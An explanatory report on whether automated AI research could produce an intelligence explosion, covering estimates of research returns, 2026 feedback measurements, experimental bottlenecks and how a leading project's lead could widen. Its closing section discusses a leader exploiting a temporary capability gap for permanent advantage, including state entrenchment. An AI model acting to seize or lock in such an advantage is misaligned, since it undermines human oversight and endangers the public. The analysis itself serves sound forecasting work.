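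The paper counts any improvement as one doubling of software if it speeds up AI research as much as doubling the number of copies would. This exchange rate avoids the need to answer Felten's question about the right scale for intelligence, but somebody still has to estimate how many extra copies a cleverer model is equivalent to.

The paper then simulates an AI developer whose systems have just taken over all its research. For each human researcher, the developer can run 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies the thinking devoted to research by 900, but the paper estimates that progress would become only about eight times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32. Progress speeds up by less because researchers working in parallel duplicate effort and share a fixed amount of computing power for experiments.

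In the simulation, r falls steadily as the software improves and reaches zero at an assumed limit. The paper puts this limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the first fully automated system. This range is the sum of two estimates. The first system might need a hundred to a million times as much computation to train as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning, so matching the brain would account for 2 to 6 orders of magnitude. Better data and learning methods might then add another 4 to 10 beyond the brain. The paper acknowledges that the second estimate involves a good deal of guesswork. The largest measured gain it cites is about two orders of magnitude, for training a model as good as GPT-2.

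The paper's results combine thousands of possible values for these parameters. They give about a 60 per cent chance that software alone would produce at least three years' worth of AI progress, at recent rates, within one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of at least ten years' worth. Thirty years' worth would require a completely different approach to AI, or limits much further away than the paper assumes.

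Most of the speed in the middle of this range comes from the initial jump in research speed. With every parameter at its median, software first doubles in about 11 days, compared with three months before automation. Progress accelerates for only eight doublings before r drops below 1, and by then a doubling still takes nearly ten days. The software doubles about 26 times in the first year, which is slightly more than three years of ordinary AI progress by the paper's measure. If the pace had stayed at eight times the pace before automation, the software would have doubled 32 times. In the median case, whether r begins slightly above or slightly below 1 matters less than how much faster research becomes when the AI systems take over.

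### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that returns could stay high for long enough. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked. The fish near the surface are easy to catch, and each later fish takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Rich countries spent over 60 per cent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, but crop yields grew more slowly.

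Thorstad also cites Bloom's finding that the productivity of computer chip research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, so the industry kept Moore's law going only by greatly expanding its research. AI systems doing research might have better memories than people and learn faster, but Thorstad argues that this would not restore the easy discoveries, because the difficulty lies in the problem itself. Even a small decline in productivity would become large over many rounds of self-improvement.

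The growth models already include such a decline, since β is above 0 in all of them, and Thorstad notes that several people who take an explosion seriously build falling productivity into their equations. The decline prevents acceleration only if it outweighs the growth of the research workforce. In Thorstad's own example of computer chips, research productivity fell steeply. But if the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort grew eighteenfold, which is only about four doublings. So r was roughly 5, meaning that each doubling of effort still brought about five doublings of output.

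People designed the chips, so the chip industry lacked the feedback that Yudkowsky called folding in, and its progress did not become explosive. Automated AI research would have that feedback, and the figures for chips show that falling research productivity alone need not stop it from accelerating progress.

Thorstad's stronger point concerns how long the returns last. He accepts that early research can have constant or even rising returns, but asks for evidence that growth would continue while intelligence increased by many orders of magnitude. No estimate of r provides that evidence, because each is an average over a limited past period. In Forethought's simulation, r falls with every doubling, which partly answers his objection, but how fast it falls depends on the assumed limit. If the limit were only two or three orders of magnitude above the first automated system, a high initial r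 would produce only a short burst of progress.

### Measurements in 2026

By 2026, AI systems were doing enough programming for economists to ask whether the feedback had become strong enough to sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one that would continue even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Fully automating research is neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

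Under their condition, growth accelerates if the product of three quantities is above 1. The first is the return to research, which corresponds to r. The second is how much a more capable AI system adds to total research effort, and the third is how much more capable AI becomes when software efficiency improves. In the simpler model, where AI does all the research and doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers, the second and third quantities multiply to 1, leaving only r. While people still do much of the work, those two quantities multiply to less than 1.

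Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. They calculate that feedback would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual increase per point has been 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs on their own.

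On the estimates used, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. Each point raises research productivity by 9 per cent, so a doubling makes research about one and a half times as productive. To sustain an acceleration, research would have to become nearly twice as productive with each doubling.

Feedback below the threshold still speeds up research. At 9 per cent, the loop has about 0.6 of the strength it needs to reach the threshold. If that fraction stayed constant while companies kept adding people and computers, software would eventually improve 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as fast as it would without the feedback. The same formula applies to a reactor that is not quite self-sustaining.

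The figure of 9 per cent comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity. In a survey of technical workers by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, respondents said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's document on its model Claude Mythos Preview gave a self-reported gain of about four times. Favaro and Clark of Anthropic reported that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. People can misjudge how much a tool helps them, and the number of lines of code merged is not a measure of research output. Cunningham and colleagues find these figures hard to interpret but note that they are rising.

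In test results published by their developers, AI models working alone generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to make a program run better. But the same models often failed at complex debugging, where they had to find out why something had gone wrong.

### How uncertain the threshold is

The 15 per cent threshold itself assumes a return to research of about 1. Other estimates of software progress would give a very different return. Cunningham and colleagues list figures for how much less computing power developers need each year to reach the same capability, and report that staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- or threefold a year. Using staff numbers as the research input gives these values of r:

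| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r if staff double each year | r if staff triple each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (main training, small models) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times (main training, largest models) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 times (main training, an earlier estimate) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10 times (all stages, highest estimate) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

If r were 2.1, the threshold would fall from 15 per cent to about 7, and the present feedback would be strong enough to sustain itself. If r were 0.6, the threshold would rise to about 26 per cent. The conclusion that feedback is too weak depends at least as much on the estimate of past software progress as on the surveys of engineers.

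Better data are available for old capabilities than for new ones. Between 2019 and 2026, the computing power needed to pretrain a model that matches GPT-2's performance fell by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 times per year. But since 2024 developers have published little about the computing power used for their best models, so the estimates at the top of the table depend heavily on guesses about how those models were trained.

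A company's spending offers another check on the 9 per cent. If the company divides its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI systems indicates how much they contribute to the research. Cunningham and colleagues multiply that share by the value of a better model relative to more copies of the old one, which earlier work estimated at between 0.15 and 0.3. By this method, a company would reach their threshold only if it spent at least half of its research budget on running AI systems, and perhaps all of it. Even the present 9 per cent would require between 30 and 60 per cent of the budget. Those shares look high for companies that also pay for researchers and experiments, so the surveys may overstate the feedback. However, the 0.15 to 0.3 estimate is out of date, and the companies have not published what they spend on running AI systems for research.

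A self-sustaining acceleration might also be narrow. AI systems could become good at making algorithms more efficient, where a computer can quickly check each attempt, without improving as fast at work whose results are slow or difficult to judge. Cunningham and colleagues treat these as separate capabilities because the acceleration requires only the narrow ones to feed back into AI research. Software efficiency could then accelerate while AI's effect on the rest of the economy did not. Some of the narrow gains would run out quickly. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast on that chip.

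In July, METR (2026) published a note by two of the economists, who called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They saw several ways an acceleration could fade but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The paper recommends that AI companies publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

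## Bottlenecks in research

Shulman and Sandberg's explanation for the late arrival of AI software weakens the rest of their argument. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg attributes the delay to serial bottlenecks: the necessary inventions are very rare, and researchers can't move on from an experiment until they have its results. The same bottlenecks that cause the hardware overhang would also make it less useful. If 10,000 people working for one year can't match 1,000 people working for ten, the thousands of copies that the spare hardware can run may not achieve much either.

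### Getting around a serial limit

Even if Sandberg's comparison is right, extra researchers could help a great deal. How much depends on λ, the exponent on research input in Jones's equation. If we ignore the growing difficulty of the problems, 10,000 people working for one year achieve 10^(λ−1) times as much as 1,000 people working for ten. If λ is 0.5, that is about 32 per cent, so the larger team does worse, as Sandberg expected. But with the same λ, a thousandfold increase in researchers makes progress about 32 times as fast. The spare hardware would be nearly useless only if λ were close to 0. At 0.1, a thousand times as many researchers would only double the pace.

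The history of AI doesn't show which value of λ is right. The twentyfold growth in computer scientists since 1970 would have raised the pace by only 35 per cent if λ were 0.1, and about 4.5-fold if it were 0.5, though in the second case harder problems could have hidden most of the gain.

Spare hardware might also let AI systems think faster, which helps when one idea depends on another. A second researcher can't start on the later idea early, but a researcher who thinks 30 times as fast reaches it in a thirtieth of the time. Experiments are harder to speed up. Suppose a research cycle takes ten days: nine for designing the experiment, writing the code and studying the results, and one for the computer to run it. Researchers who think 30 times as fast finish their part in about seven hours. The whole cycle then takes 1.3 days, so research goes 7.7 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinkers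 would have to wait a day for the computer, so faster thinking alone couldn't make research more than ten times as fast.

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument about processors in 1967, and it became known as Amdahl's law. If nobody can speed up a share *s* of the work, and the rest goes *n* times as fast, the whole goes 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*) times as fast:

| Share of the work that stays slow | Rest 10 times as fast | Rest 30 times as fast | Rest 1,000 times as fast | Upper limit |
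|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 9.2 | 23 | 91 | 100 |
| 10 per cent | 5.3 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 50 per cent | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

A tenfold gain would still be dramatic, since each year would bring ten years' worth of research. But the feedback that an intelligence explosion needs would weaken, because once experiments take up nearly all the time, a system that doubles its own speed gains almost nothing. A delay that occurs only once slows progress less than one that recurs in every cycle. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) allows for a lag of a few years before more AI research effort leads to new technology, and concludes that this would postpone a period of rapid progress but not prevent it.

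Better researchers could reduce the slow share itself. If a team usually tries ten methods before it finds one that works, and better judgement cuts that to two, the team spends a fifth as long waiting. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a related effect, in which better technology increases the amount of AI research that each unit of computing power supplies and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the research tasks complement one another, if a developer could only add more copies of its AI, those copies would increasingly have to wait for people.

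Extra copies can save some time even when each experiment depends on the result of the one before, by running the follow-ups to every possible result in advance. Suppose each experiment has two possible results, and each result calls for a different next experiment. A team that runs both follow-ups alongside the first experiment completes two steps in the time of one. To complete ten steps in that time, it must run 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 experiments, of which it will need only ten. Each further step roughly doubles the number of experiments.

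Another way to avoid the serial limit is to suppose that AI lacked only one insight, and that the limit disappeared once somebody found it. Sandberg described a breakthrough of roughly this kind, in which the right insights and experiments come together after years of disappointment. The first human-level program would probably be inefficient, so its copies could spend a while on ordinary improvements that need no great ideas. But going further might require another rare insight, in which case the serial limit would return as soon as the ordinary improvements ran out.

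### Slow experiments and the complexity brake

In 2011, the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel argued that no known bottleneck was likely to stop an intelligence explosion. IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, published their essay. By an explosion they meant a rise from human level to somewhere between 100 and 1,000 times that level, so they could ignore any limit that took effect only later. They took up the list of possible limits that Sandberg had posted on a mailing list after a workshop, where some participants expected a single winner and others expected several superintelligent systems:

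| Possible limit | Loosemore and Goertzel's reply |
|---|---|
| Economic growth and investment | Governments would compete to pay for the work, on the scale of Project Apollo |
| Slow experiments | More and cleverer researchers would find faster ways to run them |
| Complexity of the software | The system could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware |
| Scarcity of hardware | Copying would start slowly and speed up as hardware became cheaper |
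| Bandwidth | Researchers can divide up most of the work, and processors can get much faster before connections hold them back |
| Delays from the speed of light | Brain signals are so slow that electronics could carry them at least 1,000 times as fast |

Loosemore and Goertzel replied to the objection about slow experiments by noting that companies complain about good scientists being scarce and expensive, not about physical processes being too slow. They thought it would be a strange coincidence if science had run out of talent and reached the physical limit on experiments at the same moment. They concluded that there must be faster experiments that nobody has had the time or ingenuity to invent. For instance, a clever system might replace the slow growth of a silicon crystal with a few tiny experiments that give the same information.

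This is a good argument against an absolute limit, but a weaker one against a practical limit. A well-run laboratory balances its spending until another dollar of equipment is worth about as much as another dollar of scientists' time, so both limit its work. If scientists suddenly became almost free, equipment would become the main constraint.

Two of the replies also depend on each other. One is that a system whose software is too complex to improve can build faster hardware. But Loosemore and Goertzel accepted that this would require a hardware laboratory and new experiments, some of them possibly slow, so the system would have to wait for results.

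Others doubted that progress would be fast even before human-level AI arrived. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reported that Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves wrote a cautionary article for *MIT Technology Review*. They were answering Kurzweil, who expected the singularity by 2045. Their main idea was a "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists learn about the brain, the more they find they have left to understand. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their example of neurons, which prove more varied the more closely scientists examine them.

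*Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, by AI Impacts, summarizes three ways Allen saw to get the software: understand the brain in detail, copy one, or build something equivalent from scratch. He expected none of them to succeed by 2045. Copying requires knowing how the parts behave, and he thought the complexity brake slowed AI research as well as neuroscience. Important discoveries about the brain had also come irregularly, without accelerating. AI Impacts replied that he had offered too little evidence to judge, because slow progress may still be enough by a given date, and nobody had measured how fast research was progressing or how much remained to be done.

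A complexity brake would delay AI software differently from Sandberg's serial bottlenecks, because more effort can still solve a problem that keeps getting harder. A thousand new researchers could make up for a good deal of added difficulty. If Allen was right about the cause of the delay, a hardware overhang would build up and the copies would be useful when they arrived. The growing difficulty would still slow their progress afterwards, as it does in every growth model with β above 0.

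### Speed against population

Yudkowsky thought about research time in terms of "serial causal depth", the number of events that can happen one after another. Nobody could invent the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, because the jet builds on the earlier engine. He noted that Intel had not doubled its research staff to get new chips twice as fast, and inferred that the company expected its best future discoveries to depend on ones it had yet to make. Shulman, commenting on a draft, pointed out that Intel might also be waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

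Computers have a large advantage in how many steps they can carry out in sequence. A conversation that ran without a break for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, would contain about 10^12 remarks. A 2013 processor could carry out about 10^14 operations in sequence in a day. One operation is far simpler than one remark, so these numbers don't show how fast a computer could think, but they suggest that computers could carry out very long chains of reasoning.

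Yudkowsky then considered whether faster thinking would help without faster experiments. He agreed that it would do little in fields such as high-energy physics and astronomy, where the equipment is in use every minute. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescopes. But he argued that most fields are limited by how much thinking their researchers can do, because most laboratories close at night and leave expensive instruments idle while the staff sleep. Researchers who never slept would get more from the same equipment.

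By that test, modern AI research looks more like astronomy than Yudkowsky assumed. Training one of the most powerful models can take several months of continuous use of a large data centre, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Because the machines already run day and night, better-rested or faster researchers would have no idle machine time to use, though they could still choose better experiments.

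Yudkowsky accepted that physical delays might hold back a fast-thinking system, comparing them to the delayed neutrons in Fermi's reactor, but he expected the system to get past them fairly soon. He pictured a civilisation of fast thinkers shut in a box with a slow internet connection, extracting everything they could from existing data and looking for the quickest way to build faster tools. His argument holds only if a quick way exists and the thinkers can find it mostly by thought.

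Yudkowsky had less faith in large numbers of people. In 1999, Garry Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against a "World Team" in which more than 50,000 people took part at least once. Four young chess stars and a fifth master advised the team, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never worked so hard on a game. Yudkowsky concluded that the crowd had played far better than its best members would have alone, but still couldn't combine 5,000 brains well enough to beat one. He later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions during the game, which he said substantially weakened the evidence.

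The game is a poor model of a population of AI systems, as Yudkowsky partly recognised. Most of the voters were weak players, and they could share their thoughts only in words. If one AI system learned to play like Kasparov, its owner could copy the skill to all the others, and perhaps copy a half-finished line of analysis too. This would remove the problem of weak members, but a thousand copies of Kasparov might still think of mostly the same moves.

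Yudkowsky believed that science had the same difficulty as the World Team. An extra decade seemed to produce much more progress than extra scientists did. He considered two flattering explanations. Fields might add scientists just fast enough to keep up with harder problems, or discoveries might have to come in sequence. Although he expected an intelligence explosion, he conceded that under either explanation, AI systems spreading to new hardware would scale little better than human scientists do. This is the same tension that Sandberg described.

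Yudkowsky avoided this problem by favouring explanations that blame people and their institutions for how badly research scales. Old scientists may block new ideas until they retire, and committees may fund the wrong people. A large organisation may have room for only a few people who feel that their work matters, which would explain why a ten-person company can seem as inventive as a corporation of ten thousand. AI systems need not share these faults, so adding more of them could speed up research more than adding people does. Yudkowsky admitted that the sociology of science was not his field, and he offered impressions rather than measurements. If he was wrong about the cause, a population of AI copies would be much less useful than he supposed.

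### Computing power for experiments

These early writers mostly pictured slow experiments as physical ones, involving crystals, proteins or telescopes. An AI researcher's experiment is usually a training run that tests a new method on a smaller model. A training run needs no laboratory, but it uses the same computers that would run the artificial researchers.

In the earlier example, a training cluster could run about 580,000 copies of a model. Suppose the developer runs 290,000 copies on half the cluster and uses the other half for experiments. Over 90 days, the experiments can use half as much computation as a full training run. That is enough for 500 experiments at a thousandth of full scale, or one for every 580 copies. A thousand human researchers with the same half-cluster would have one experiment for every two people.

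How much this matters depends on whether better thinking can take the place of experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. When σ is 0, the two inputs work only in a fixed proportion, like drivers and taxis, and extra drivers without taxis are useless. When σ is high, either input can do most of the other's work. The usual formula for research input is

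R = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour (human or artificial) and γ is the weight on computing power. If we measure K and L so that both start at 1, R also starts at 1.

At σ = 0.5 and with K fixed at 1, the formula becomes R = 1/(γ + (1−γ)/L), which is Amdahl's law with γ as the slow share. The table below sets γ at 0.3:

| σ | R with 1,000 times the labour | R with unlimited labour |
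|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 31 | 123 |
| 1 | 126 | no limit |
| 2 | 503 | no limit |

If σ is below 1 and hardware is fixed, research input can't rise above a ceiling, however many copies the developer runs. Progress then slows as the remaining problems get harder. But the ceiling can be very high when σ is only slightly below 1, so the size of σ matters more for predicting the first few years than whether it is below 1.

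Whether progress keeps accelerating also depends on r, the return to software research. When σ is above 1, r must exceed 1. When σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1/(1−γ). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that σ is exactly 1 for technological research in general and gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, because wages make up about 70 per cent of American research spending. The threshold for r would then be about 1.4. When σ is below 1, no value of r is enough unless discoveries get easier as software improves. If they did, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which is hard to believe.

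### Opposite answers from four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025) set out these conditions in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and also tried to measure σ. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years, so the companies bought more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the size of this response. If a 1 per cent fall in the relative price of computing power goes with a rise of more than 1 per cent in computing power per employee, σ is above 1.

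In their baseline model, σ was 2.58. Labour replaced computing power easily, and an explosion on fixed hardware looked possible.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, supposing that a researcher needs a test close to the size of the best current model rather than a fixed amount of computing power. They measured the number of such tests by dividing a company's research computing power by the amount it used for training. Models had grown so fast that the cost of one near-frontier test had risen faster than wages, even as computing power got cheaper. With this change, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that more thinking achieves nothing without more tests.

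The estimate near 0 is based on very little data. Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training. This makes the number of frontier tests the same in all 27 observations. The regression therefore can't measure how companies behaved when they had more or fewer tests, and its estimate comes from how staff numbers changed with prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

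The baseline has problems too. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. With data from 2020 onwards, σ fell to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, which is too imprecise to rule out a value below 1. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently, σ fell to 0.89. They describe that result as similar to the others, though it is below 1. The difference is small in practice, because with γ at 0.3, a σ of 0.89 would still let research input rise up to about 17,000-fold. The choice between raw computing power and frontier tests matters far more.

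### Cheaper experiments

Forethought had replied to the worry about experiments a few months earlier, arguing that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for experiments as well as for running the artificial researchers. If a laptop could train a model as good as GPT-3, a large OpenAI model of 2020, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Artificial researchers could also waste fewer runs by finding bugs beforehand, comparing each result with every earlier one, and stopping an experiment as soon as its outcome was clear. Some work, such as writing better instructions for a model or connecting it to tools, needs little computing power.

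If software efficiency doubles, the same machines can run twice as many researchers and twice as many experiments of a given kind. Research input therefore doubles even if researchers and experiments can't replace each other. This removes the ceiling, so acceleration again requires only that r exceed 1.

This argument fails if the necessary experiments grow along with the best models. When efficiency doubles, a developer can build a better model with the same hardware, but a test near the new frontier takes as much of the cluster as the old one did, so the number of frontier tests stays the same. In an intermediate case, each doubling of efficiency makes the necessary test about 41 per cent larger, and the number of tests the cluster can run also rises by about 41 per cent. If thought can't replace tests at all, progress then accelerates only if r is above 2, which is well above Forethought's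 later median estimate of 1.2.

Small tests might be enough, since developers can often predict the properties of large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. If this ability stays fixed, it multiplies the number of useful tests only once, for example by a thousand. To remove the bottleneck, it would have to keep improving, so that researchers could judge each new frontier model from models trained with a smaller and smaller fraction of its computing power.

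Training the next full model also takes time. Forethought considers a two-month training run and a 30-fold gain in efficiency. A developer could use part of the gain to make the next run a third as long and the rest to make the model ten times as large. If every generation repeated this, the runs would take 60 days, then 20, then about a week, and would total no more than 90 days. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an intelligence explosion without preventing it. But researchers would have to find each 30-fold gain in less time than the last, with only a brief period to study each new model.

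### Improvements that need larger computers

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence on what small tests can reveal. An earlier study of language models had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of these gains by removing individual improvements from a small modern model and measuring how much more computing power it then needed. Most of the improvements they tested reduced the computing power needed by less than half. Together, the improvements made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design. This was less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains, because the improvements overlapped. Adding estimates for methods they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76 times.

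Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in large models. The LSTM, an older network design, reads text one piece at a time and keeps a running memory, while the Transformer, introduced in 2017, compares many pieces at once. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the 2023 trend for notable models, which is well below that year's largest training runs, and estimated a 352-fold gap.

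The other large contribution came from dividing computing power better between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. An influential 2020 study recommended putting most of any increase into larger models. In 2022, a DeepMind study known by the name of its model, Chinchilla, found that both should grow in equal proportion. This change increased efficiency another 3.7-fold at the same scale. Together, the two changes account for about 10.4 of the 11.7 doublings in efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, or 88 per cent.

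If this is right, past progress in software is a poor guide to progress on fixed hardware. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of modern models trained with more computing power every year but no new ideas. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage increases with scale, but it doesn't grow at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Anyone who estimated r from the LSTM comparison would credit researchers with gains that came from buying chips and would stop when the purchases stopped.

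The results also suggest that ordinary improvements are unlikely to follow quickly from one great insight. The changes that worked equally well at every scale together produced less than a tenfold improvement over the period. Developers gained much more from rare design changes, which is close to what Sandberg supposed in 2010.

The study's evidence on the value of small experiments is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an important idea may look unimpressive, or even harmful, until someone tries it at scale. The 2020 advice about model size went wrong partly because it relied on small models. Yet Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage with models of at most 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Patient artificial researchers could run that kind of test on every promising idea, but they would have to test each one at several sizes. They would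 also lack the advantage Gundlach and colleagues had of already knowing which design had won.

Their own extrapolation deserves the same caution, because it runs from those tiny models to a training run of about 10^22 operations, and small errors in the slope would greatly change the 352-fold figure. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTM. The reconstructed total of 3,360-fold is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, and better data and other changes they didn't test might explain the difference. They also stopped at 2023, before most of the recent work on reinforcement learning and long reasoning.

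Work from 2026 has improved models of the bottleneck but added no new measurements of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites Whitfill and Wu's worry about experiments but omits experimental computing power to focus on when AI labour can replace human labour. Cunningham and colleagues include this computing power among several inputs that could weaken the feedback as AI systems improve. People might still have to supply judgement that AI systems lack. Good training data might also run short, although Cunningham and colleagues cite work suggesting that better algorithms mostly stretch the data developers already have. An acceleration could therefore start on its own and weaken later if one input fell behind.

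In the wider model, the company can add to its hardware. Better AI raises economic output, which pays for more computing power and data, and these can relieve the shortage. Research would then continue at a pace set partly by the supply of electricity, money and chips.

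## How a lead widens and what could make it permanent

Bottlenecks slow both the leading project and its rivals. A project pulls ahead if it improves a great deal before the others reach its starting point. In Yudkowsky's extremely local takeoff scenario, the nearest rival starts only seven days behind, yet the leader can stop it from ever catching up. This requires growth fast enough for a week to matter and a leader able to act on its advantage within that week.

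### Leads in time and gaps in capability

A lead is a length of time, and a capability gap is a difference at one moment. Suppose two projects follow the same path, one of them a time T behind the other. The follower is now where the leader was T ago. If A(t) is the leader's capability at time t, the gap is

A(t)/A(t − T),

which is the factor by which the leader has improved during the last T.

Under exponential growth, a leader whose lead in time is fixed stays ahead by a constant factor. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the effective computing power used to train leading models grows more than tenfold a year. At exactly tenfold, a three-month lead gives the leader 10^(3/12), or about 1.8, times as much effective computing power as its rival. A seven-day lead gives it less than 5 per cent more.

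Now suppose the leader automates its research and its growth jumps to tenfold a month. The follower still grows at the old rate, so the gap widens to a factor of about 15 after one month, 120 after two and 1,000 after three. Then the follower makes the same jump, and the gap stays at 1,000, although the follower has been three months behind throughout.

By the same paper's estimate, GPT-4 used between 100,000 and a million times as much effective training compute as GPT-2, which was about four years older. GPT-2 wrote grammatical nonsense, while GPT-4 could answer difficult questions about science and law. Counted in factors of ten, a 1,000-fold gap is at least half the distance between those two models, and a 1.8-fold gap is about a twentieth of it.

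Even with tenfold growth each month, a seven-day lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of only 1.7. To turn a week into a factor of 1,000, the leader would have to grow tenfold every 56 hours. Growth is much slower in Forethought's simulation of automated research. In its median case, software efficiency takes about ten days to double at its fastest, so a week's lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of about 1.6. A three-month lead gives a factor of more than 250, because the leader completes eight doublings before the follower has automated anything. On those figures, a project has a serious problem if it is a few months behind, but not if it is a few days behind.

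The lead in time stays fixed in these examples because the follower repeats the leader's history exactly, but it can also widen. If the leader has more computers and doubles its software every month, while the follower needs a month and a half for each doubling, the leader takes 12 months to complete twelve doublings and the follower takes 18. A lead that began at three months then grows to nine.

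In Yudkowsky's local scenario, the leader takes off through an algorithmic idea that nobody else has. If a rival is a week behind in every other respect but would need a year to find that idea, it is a year behind. The seven-day figure therefore describes a rival that will find the idea a week later, which makes it a demanding test of how quickly the leader can widen its lead.

### Growth that accelerates towards a date

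The gap can become much larger if growth itself keeps accelerating. Suppose capability follows

dA/dt = c A^(1+φ),

where c is a constant and φ is greater than 0. (If AI systems do all the research on fixed hardware, φ is λ − β in the notation of Jones's equation.) The solution rises in proportion to (t* − t)^(−1/φ), where t* is the date on which the model's capability becomes infinite. The follower traces the same curve but reaches infinity at t* + T, so the gap at time t is

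((t* + T − t)/(t* − t))^(1/φ).

With φ = 0.5, the exponent is 2. A week before t*, a rival seven days behind has 14 days left while the leader has 7, so the gap is a factor of (14/7)², or 4. A day before t*, the rival has 8 days left while the leader has 1, so the gap is a factor of 8², or 64.

| Leader's time until t* | Time the leader needs for its next doubling | Gap for a rival 7 days behind |
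|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 8 days | 1.6 |
| 1 week | 2 days | 4 |
| 1 day | 7 hours | 64 |
| 1 hour | 18 minutes | about 28,600 |

Almost all of the gap opens at the end, which fits Yudkowsky's description of a large spike in ability late in the process. Someone comparing the two projects four weeks before t* would see a modest difference and might reasonably expect it to stay modest.

But the large numbers in the table require doublings that take hours or minutes. If experiments, training runs or anything else set a minimum doubling time d, a lead of T can't produce a gap larger than 2^(T/d). A seven-day lead gives at most a factor of about 11 if the minimum is two days, and at most 2 if it is a week. Bottlenecks could therefore undermine the seven-day claim without stopping an intelligence explosion, as long as they keep each doubling from becoming much shorter than the lead.

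### When the leader reaches a ceiling

No real system becomes infinitely capable, so at some point the leader's progress must slow or stop. Take the case with φ = 0.5, count the leader's capability a week before t* as 1, and suppose that nothing can exceed 10,000. The leader reaches this ceiling less than two hours before t*. The follower continues along its own curve:

| Days after the leader reaches the ceiling | Follower's capability | Gap |
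|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | about 10,200 |
| 3 | 3 | about 3,400 |
| 6 | 43 | about 230 |
| 7 | 10,000 | 1 |

For six days the leader is hundreds or thousands of times as capable as its rival, and a day later the two are equal. Growth alone makes the advantage from a seven-day lead enormous, but that advantage lasts only seven days.

The relative gap also shrinks if growth only slows down. When capability grows as the fifth power of time, as it eventually does in Jones's equation with r = 0.8 and β = 1, a leader with a three-month head start is about 4.2 times as capable as the follower after one year and 1.14 times as capable after ten. The follower never overtakes the leader, but the difference gradually becomes negligible.

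A leader that wants a permanent advantage must therefore use the gap while it exists. Shulman and Armstrong similarly thought that a national monopoly on an intelligence explosion could have permanent consequences, such as totalitarianism, if the state used it to secure its own position.

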